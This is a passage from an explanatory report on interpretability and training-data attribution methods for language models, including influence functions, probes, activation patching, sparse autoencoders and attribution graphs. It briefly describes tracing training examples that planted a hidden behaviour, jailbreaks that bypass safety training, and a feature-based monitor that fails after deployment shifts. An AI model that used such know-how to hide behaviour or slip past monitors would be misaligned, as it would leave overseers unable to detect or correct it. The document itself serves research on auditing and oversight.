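Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so that only known documents could have taught it the answers. TRAK ranked the right document first 88% of the time when one document stated each fact, but when 50 documents did, only 7% of them appeared in its top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 recovered every document, helped by the unusual invented names that the questions and documents shared. EK-FAC also recovered all of them when it used the revised loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On a second task, about invented rules, this version of EK-FAC averaged only 55%, compared with 100% for BM25.

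*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the training examples, such as Microsoft with Google, to remove the advantage of shared words. On a model with eight billion parameters, BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with a query, then placed 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50, while comparing gradients placed 63% there. Comparing the model's activations did as well as comparing gradients and took much less computation. *DATE-LM* also used BM25 and gradient similarity to select training data for a smaller model. In the later of two training stages, both methods led to an average score of 50.26%, but gradient similarity needed 11 times as much computation as BM25.

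These results show that simple similarity can be good enough for finding relevant documents, but not that it finds the same documents as influence methods. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC on 100,000 documents. For the OLMo2-1B model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. That is far more than the 0.1% expected by chance, but an auditor with only one list would miss most of the documents on the other.

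Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and found a similar problem. Methods based on gradients, activations, separate text encoders and shared words mostly ranked the training data differently from one another. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

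Even within one method, the results depend on the quantity being explained. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports an experiment on finding training examples that planted a hidden behaviour in a model. Planted examples made up 15% of the top twentieth of the ranking when the method explained the model's loss on its whole response, and 34% when it explained the margin by which the model preferred its answer, compared with 11% in a random ranking.

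### Objections to relying on influence estimates

Many researchers doubt that influence functions work in deep networks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found them a poor match for the effect of removing a training example. Later researchers reinterpreted them as estimates of a more local change around the trained weights, and EK-FAC estimates that quantity well. But this defence no longer addresses the effect of removing an example, and Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the local quantity reflects what happens in training. Yu and colleagues' removal experiments are a better reply, because they show that a ranking can identify examples that matter even if its scores are inaccurate.

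Retraining a large model for every disputed output would cost far too much. Even estimating the influence of training examples took Anders and colleagues about an hour on 16 graphics processors for each prompt, with a model of about one billion parameters and a small sample of its data. Researchers can test a method on smaller models instead, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influence models consistently across scale. However, the passages linked to the shutdown reply differed greatly between the small and the large model, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a list of documents found for one model applies to a larger one.

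Most companies that deploy a language model do not have the data its developer trained it on, so they cannot check claims about that data. They may have the data they used for fine-tuning, and repeating the fine-tuning costs much less than training the whole model.

### What an auditor may infer

Suppose a bank fine-tuned a model on its past decisions and says the model learned from 500 of them to refuse a certain type of applicant. If TRAK or EK-FAC ranks those 500 records highly, the auditor has a reason to investigate them. But to support its claim, the bank would have to repeat the fine-tuning without those records, using several random seeds. It would also have to compare the results with models fine-tuned on all the records and with models fine-tuned after removing 500 randomly chosen refusals.

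If the applicant's refusal score falls clearly further without the 500 records than in either comparison, the auditor may conclude that the refusal depended on those records, given the rest of the data. If the score does not fall, other records may have taught the model the same thing, as D did for C. The auditor should also check how the new models treat other applicants, because removing the records may have made these models more lenient towards everyone.

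If the 500 applicants shared both a short credit history and a district, the bank could separate their effects by replacing only the postcodes in the records and fine-tuning again. A large fall in the applicant's score would be evidence that the model had learned to use the district.

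## How do methods that look inside a model work?

Retraining can show that a model learned to use an applicant's district, but not how the finished model gets from the words of an application to a refusal. The intermediate steps are in the model's activations, which are unlabelled numbers, and researchers have several methods for interpreting them.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the input from the model's activations. Suppose a fourth bank wants to know whether its language model represents missed payments. Its researchers run the model on 1,000 applications, half of which mention missed payments, and save the activations at one layer just before the model gives its decision. They then train a probe, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum:

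probe score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and training adjusts the w's and b until the score is positive for applications with missed payments and negative for the others. The language model stays unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on applications not used in training. They can repeat the procedure at every layer to find where the information becomes available.

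According to Barez and colleagues, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length from a layer's activations. Some also used the probe's weights to identify individual neurons that had learned a concept.

Probes take little compute to train, but each one detects only the concept its makers chose and labelled. A probe for missed payments would not reveal that the model also infers the district from the employer's name. If the applicants with missed payments in the sample tended to write longer applications, the probe might also be detecting length instead of missed payments.

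If the fourth bank's probe classifies 95% of unseen applications correctly, the bank can claim that activations at that layer contain enough information to tell which of these applications mention missed payments. But the model might not use that information.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies particular activations from one run of the model into another to test whether they affect the output. It needs two prompts that differ in the item of interest. At the fourth bank, the original application mentions missed payments, and the altered one is identical except for a clean payment record.

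The researchers also have to choose a score. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the raw numbers a language model gives every possible token before it computes probabilities. Here, the score is the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve". The researchers run the model on the original application and save its activations. They run it on the altered application and note the score. Then they run it on the altered application again, but overwrite the activations of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.

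Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of a component as a difference:

effect = score after patching − score on the altered prompt

Suppose the fourth bank gets these results, with "refuse" and "approve" as the only possible answers:

| Run | Score | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Original application | 3.0 | 95% |
| Altered application | −1.0 | 27% |
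| Altered application with one component's original activations | 2.0 | 88% |

The effect is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. Researchers often divide it by the whole gap between the two prompts:

share restored = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4 = 75%

Copying the activations of this one component turned an approval back into a refusal. The bank could repeat the test on other components and at other positions in the text to map where the information about missed payments affects the decision.

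The percentage depends on the score. The same patch restores about 90% of the gap when we measure the probability of "refuse" instead of the logits. Lan and colleagues warn that choosing between logits and probabilities can change which components look most important. The percentages for different components also don't have to add up to 100%. For example, two components that carry the same information might each restore 75% on their own.

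The bank can claim from this test that the component's original activations were enough to restore three-quarters of the difference for this pair of applications and this score. The test does not show that the component performs three-quarters of the computation.

### Sparse autoencoders and the naming of features

A component can contain thousands of numbers, so researchers want to find smaller parts with a clear meaning. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

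A toy model with two neurons can represent three concepts this way:

- missed payments: (1, 0)
- short credit history: (0, 1)
- postcode in a certain district: (−1, −1)

The first neuron's value rises for missed payments and falls for the postcode, so no single label fits it. But if an application has only one of the three concepts, you can tell which one from the two neurons' values together. If it has all three, their effects cancel out to (0, 0), the same as for an application with none. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

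Sparse autoencoders use this to separate the concepts. From the activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes a strength for each of its features, and most of these strengths should be zero. Each feature also has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers like the pairs above. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training on a large amount of text makes this quantity as small as possible:

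loss = (activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × penalty on active features

The penalty matters because many combinations of features can rebuild the same activations. In the toy model, missed payments at strength 1 gives (1, 0), and so does missed payments at strength 2 combined with short history and postcode at strength 1 each. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 1 for the first solution and 4 for the second, so training favours the first. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand, so training has to find them too. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters.

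Researchers, or a language model, then label each feature by the texts that activate it most strongly. The labels are often much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found this with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers took twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, because the concept had split into several narrower features. Features also became less general when the researchers used more of them.

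A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A feature labelled "missed payments" might stay inactive when an applicant has missed mortgage payments, because another feature covers those. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring how many of the relevant cases activate a feature.

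A feature's label supports the claim that the feature tends to be active on texts like the ones examined, which share what the label describes. The concept may still be present in the activations when the feature is inactive.

### From features to a circuit

A feature or an attention head is only one part of a computation. Lan and colleagues describe a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose connections show how information flows between them. A circuit is the part of that graph responsible for a particular behaviour. One way to find a circuit is to patch many components, keep those with large effects, and then remove them from the proposed circuit one at a time to check that each is necessary.

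An attribution graph is a more detailed diagram that uses features as its nodes and covers a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of the model's MLPs from their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training again minimizes a reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features.

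The researchers then substitute the transcoder for the MLPs, which gives them a replacement model made of features they can try to label. For the prompt they want to explain, they copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the output on this prompt is exactly the same as the original model's. With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

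contribution = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature with strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the next feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Finally, the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

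### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first have worked out the state. The main path in the graph has these steps:

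1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. The features for Texas and for naming a capital together activate features that promote "Austin".
4. Those features make "Austin" the most likely next token.

The graph also has a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

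Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. They had finalized their labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features stayed largely unchanged, and the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

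They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. They then reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, but some needed a stronger change.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions in the text but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the tokens after "(B)" when that option is correct, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

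Error nodes leave another gap because nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features by default. If the fourth bank's model refused a loan because something had suppressed a feature that normally leads to approval, the default graph would not show that feature.

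Without error nodes and fixed attention patterns, the replacement model is a fairly poor copy of the original. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement built with the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so the test excluded many easy cases.

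Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Their published examples come from the successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Outsiders can now build such graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic released the code in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

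An attribution graph by itself supports a claim about one path through the replacement model on one prompt. After the suppression and swap tests, Lindsey and colleagues can also claim that the features they labelled "Texas" helped Claude 3.5 Haiku complete this sentence. They cannot rule out other paths, and their graph shows another path to the same answer.

### The Jacobian lens

Some methods translate activations directly into words. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into token scores. This works reasonably well in late layers but badly in early ones, where the model represents information in a different form.

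Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it states how much each number in the final vector would change for a very small change in each number of an earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables for 1,000 prompts, covering the effect on the current token and on all later ones, and averaged them:

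J = average of (change in a final vector / small change in the vector at this layer)

token scores = the model's output step applied to (J × the vector at this layer)

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context. Once researchers have computed J for a layer, each reading takes one matrix multiplication and the output step.

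When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also provides a direction for each token, so Gurnee and colleagues could replace the "spider" part of the activations with an "ant" part and leave the rest unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

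They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap made the answer that matches the new concept the most likely one in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the possible objection that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8".

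Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with probes. For each intermediate concept, they built a probe direction by averaging the activations on prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with the answer.

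A word can appear in the lens without affecting the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but when continuing the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, although no numbers for the line length appeared. So a postcode may have influenced a loan refusal even if "postcode" is missing from the lens's list.

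The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how words relate to each other, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. A word's presence in the list means only that, averaged over the sample of prompts, activations like these make the model more likely to produce the word at some point. This is a weaker claim than the one in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes the model as having the word "on its mind".

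### Models that describe activations in words

A list of words cannot show that the applicant's former employer, not the applicant, missed the payments. To get whole sentences, researchers train a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to describe activations. One type, the activation oracle, receives activations and a question about them in ordinary language. It is trained on examples with known answers.

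Another version, the natural-language autoencoder, works without such answers. It turns the activations into a written description and then rebuilds them from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the features.

Once an oracle exists, an auditor can ask it a new question straight away instead of collecting labelled applications and training another probe. This may save the auditor time, but Gurnee and colleagues write that methods which describe activations in free text need substantially more resources than the Jacobian lens. However, these methods can express relations and longer concepts that the lens cannot.

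They are also more likely to produce invented content, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. An oracle is itself a language model, so it can produce a sensible answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge from its training. If an auditor asks which district led to a refusal, the oracle might output a poor district even if the activations contain no information about districts. A natural-language autoencoder has a weaker version of this problem, because its description can contain false details and still be good enough to rebuild most of the activations.

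The auditor could give the oracle activations from an application that contains no clue to the district and ask the same question. If the oracle still names a district, the auditor can't rely on its answers to that question. If it answers that the district can't be determined, and is usually right on other applications where the auditor knows the district, the auditor can claim that the oracle recovers this information from activations of this kind. Without such tests, the auditor knows only that a language model produced this text when given these activations and this question.

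## What evidence does a claim about internal mechanisms need?

People often claim more from these methods than the experiments support. When a probe detects missed payments in a model's activations, they write that "the model represents missed payments", and they call a component that restores 75% of a score "the mechanism behind the refusal". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should say what kind of causal question a claim answers and then check that their evidence is of the same kind. They use three levels defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (association, intervention and counterfactual), and evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next.

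### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, researchers collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and check whether the activations at some layer predict which prompts it refused. If they do, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

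To test the claim by intervention, researchers overwrite the activations at that layer and check whether the model refuses more or less often. If the rate changes, they can claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still don't know whether the model has other mechanisms for refusal, or whether the same change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

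A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, researchers take one prompt on which a jailbreak worked and ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run. To extend it to other prompts, they would need a structural model of how the internal variables depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable at present, even though anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with different activations. Researchers who do this have to decide what to hold fixed. If they overwrite one layer, later layers respond and may compensate, so whether the model "would have answered without this layer" can depend on whether the researchers let the later layers respond. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question under what conditions activation patching gives the answer to a true counterfactual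 in a transformer.

Joshi and colleagues checked how often papers use language that is too strong for their methods. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, compared the wording and the method of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. Typically, a paper called a patching result "the circuit" or said that a model "encodes" something. The share falls to 47% if such phrases are treated as conventions. The language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

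### Sufficient and necessary components

A patching experiment can show that a component is sufficient to change an output without showing that it is necessary. Suppose two components of the fourth bank's model, A and B, both carry the information about missed payments. The refusal score is again the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve":

| Components that carry "missed payments" | Score | Decision |
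|---|---|---|
| A and B (original application) | 3.0 | Refuse |
| Only A | 2.0 | Refuse |
| Only B | 2.0 | Refuse |
| Neither (altered application) | −1.0 | Approve |

Copying A's original activations into the altered application raises the score from −1.0 to 2.0, so A is sufficient for a refusal. Copying A's activations from the altered application into the original lowers the score only from 3.0 to 2.0, so A is not necessary. Researchers might call A the mechanism if they ran only the first experiment, or conclude that A hardly matters if they ran only the second. The model would still refuse the loan if a developer disabled A.

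Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse an earlier recommendation to patch in both directions. Even a component that passes both tests may be only part of the mechanism, so these tests do not show that an explanation is complete or unique.

The second experiment also depends on what replaces A's activations. Researchers can use activations from another prompt, an average over many prompts, or zero. Zeros may be unlike anything the model encountered in training, so the score might drop sharply and make A look essential even if it isn't. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports that earlier work by Miller and colleagues found circuit scores to be highly sensitive to such choices, even when they seem insignificant.

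### The same model under different settings

Mahale tested how much these choices affect what a company might tell a regulator. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation that covers their general logic. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement for such a document. Each statement described whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

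The task was indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour is in early layers and spread over many components. The next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers and in few components.

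Agreeing on one setting beforehand would not have solved the problem. The statements still differed in 59% of pairs with the same evaluation metric, and in 70% with the same method of ablation (removing a component's contribution). Some of the disagreement arises because the settings select circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers dominated, the disagreement fell to 27%. For random circuits of the same size it was 38%, so the search had found real information about the model, but not enough to locate the behaviour.

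This single-author preprint covers one small model and one task, and Mahale says nobody has tested whether the result holds at scale. The analyses that produced a circuit were also spread unevenly across four metrics, with just over half using the same one.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), as Mahale summarises it, found this when the researchers varied the inputs and kept the task the same. In Mahale's experiment, however, the circuits agreed in function hardly more than by chance. The two studies varied different things, so neither refutes the other. A supplier who relies on this possibility would have to test whether its own circuits are interchangeable.

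### When several explanations fit the evidence

Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out all the alternatives. If several explanations pass every test, the evidence supports them as a group but cannot show which one is right. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

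Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check all or most of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, including:

- (x or y) and not (x and y)
- (x and not y) or (y and not x)

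Both give the right answer for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. One might expect examining the network to show which steps it uses.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's outputs on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

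As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which gives some hope for language models because they perform many tasks with the same weights. But nobody can list every circuit in a large transformer, so the experiment cannot show how serious the problem is there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

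### The dispute over group operations

Researchers have also defended rival explanations of the same kind of network. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations where combining any two gives another operation in the set, and each one can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form a group. Several teams trained small networks to take two operations from a group and output the single operation with the same effect, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

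Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. One can assign every rearrangement a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network:

1. turns the inputs a and b into their matrices;
2. multiplies these to get the matrix for "a and b combined";
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each possible answer c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is largest for the right answer.

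They reported finding the matrices from step 1 in the network's embeddings (the vectors for its inputs) and the product from step 2 in its MLP activations.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) explained such networks using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, such as all the rearrangements of a deck that put a given card on top. Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for the matrix account also fitted cosets, while some of their own evidence fitted only cosets. They could not confirm that the network looks up matrices for its inputs, except for one very simple kind of matrix.

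*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not precisely explained how the neurons work together. It also introduced a demanding test, in which the researchers turned an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum with less computation than checking every input.

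The researchers applied this to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five items. Checking every input proved that the networks were 100% accurate. Proofs based on the coset explanation could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%, while proofs based on the researchers' own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, and 91.7% for the 55 networks it fitted. It did not fit the other 45, even though the researchers had every weight and could run all 14,400 possible inputs. An explanation that is right for one trained network can therefore be wrong for another with the same design and task. The coset idea has survived in some form, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes approximate cosets in networks that learned clock arithmetic.

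### Must there be one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's own computation contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, and argue that this explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues' results do not disprove this, because a unique explanation may exist even if current tests cannot identify it. But a researcher who finds an explanation that passes the tests cannot assume it is the ideal one.

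Their account still helps an auditor ask better questions. They want a mechanistic explanation to be detailed enough to run like a program, with steps an auditor can locate in the model's layers. A supplier who says the model "combines credit history with missed payments" should therefore be able to say which layer does this and what value an auditor should find there for a new application. Méloux and colleagues add that a supplier should have a causal reason for leaving parts of the model out of the explanation. If a circuit reproduces the refusals, the auditor should also ask what the rest of the network contributes.

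### When any algorithm fits any network

A supplier might respond by writing down an algorithm and testing whether the model follows it. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. Suppose the algorithm first works out whether the applicant missed payments, then uses the answer to decide. Researchers take the activations that supposedly hold this answer for one application and patch them into the model's run on another. If the model follows the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm gives after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

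The right activations are hard to find because information is spread over many neurons, so researchers fit a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Most use linear maps, which can only form weighted sums, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any network fits any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations. Intuitively, a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

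In experiments with powerful maps, language models with random weights fitted the algorithm for indirect object identification with a score of 100%, although they had learned nothing. The smallest trained models, which cannot do the task, also fitted the algorithm.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. But they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a score achieved with a simple map is more informative than the same score achieved with a complex one. An auditor needs to know which kind of map the supplier used and how well it scores on an untrained copy of the model.

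### Tests on models that have learned nothing

An untrained copy of the model is one null baseline, a case where a method should find nothing. Adebayo and colleagues proposed similar sanity checks for saliency maps in 2018. If a method gives much the same result for a trained network and a random one, the result cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. As another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a stable representation.

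Researchers trained autoencoders on all the versions and sampled 100 features from each. Another language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts would activate that feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more clearly in the smaller models.

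The autoencoders' features still differed between the trained and random models in a way that the scores did not reflect. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. A random network can still pass on information about which words it received, so a feature may be accurately labelled "the word 'postcode'" even if the model has learned nothing about postcodes. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models and measures of how abstract the features are.

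### Neuron descriptions that failed a harder test

Even high-scoring descriptions of single neurons can be unreliable. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-scoring neurons on new sentences. When a description implied that a neuron would activate, the neuron did so 64% of the time. The descriptions also missed half of the cases in which a neuron did activate.

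The original scores were high because they came from just ten text passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the false description can still get a perfect score, because 2001 will rarely appear in five random passages.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For example, they could run "The year after 2023 is" with a neuron's activation copied from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carried the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, intervening on neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as intervening on random ones. Intervening on neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much more effect. The study used old models, and many researchers now study autoencoder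 features instead of neurons, but it still shows why an auditor should test a description on cases chosen to prove it wrong.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers think these standards test for the wrong thing. Joshi and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable task where success would bring the real goal closer and judge methods by their results on it. Heap and colleagues found that feature-quality scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing, which supports part of this view. A pragmatist may not care which of two circuits is the true one if both predict what a model will do.

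The same disagreement arose over interventions that might work through "dormant" pathways, which the model does not normally use. Méloux and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues considered explanations from such interventions misleading. Wu and colleagues replied that people can still use the explanations to predict and control the model. Both can be right, since a pathway that can be used to change the model's behaviour need not be part of how the model usually works.

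Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that success on a task is not enough, and that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism even when conditions change somewhat, and predictive if it reveals problems before they occur.

Suppose the fourth bank builds a monitor that reads one internal feature and flags refusals in which the applicant's district played a part. The monitor is right 95% of the time on the test set, but it misses most such refusals after the bank expands to a new region. Most applicants from the affected districts in the test data had also missed payments, and the feature was tracking the missed payments. Similar failures have occurred in practice. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat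 data but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

The monitor met the pragmatic standard until the expansion. A pragmatist could answer that the bank should have tested it on applications from the new region and kept checking after launch. That is good advice, but the bank cannot test every possible change. To choose the important ones, it needs some idea of what the feature responds to. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use.

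Lee and colleagues' standard would have required the bank to state that the feature tracks the district and to derive predictions from this claim. The feature should stay inactive for an applicant from another district who has missed payments, and become active for one from an affected district who has missed none. Testing a few dozen such applications before launch would probably have exposed the error. However, this works only if somebody thinks of missed payments as an alternative explanation. Joshi and colleagues hope that identifiability theory can show in advance which assumptions to check. In this case, the assumption is that district and missed payments vary independently in the data. They acknowledge that their framework still has to be tested on future failures.

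The evidence the bank needs therefore depends on what it claims. If it says only that the monitor catches 95% of these refusals among applications like last year's, a fresh sample of such applications is enough. If it tells a supervisor that the monitor detects the use of an applicant's district, it also needs results from applications in which the district and the payment record would lead to different decisions.

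## Do expert-system explanation frameworks fit learned representations?

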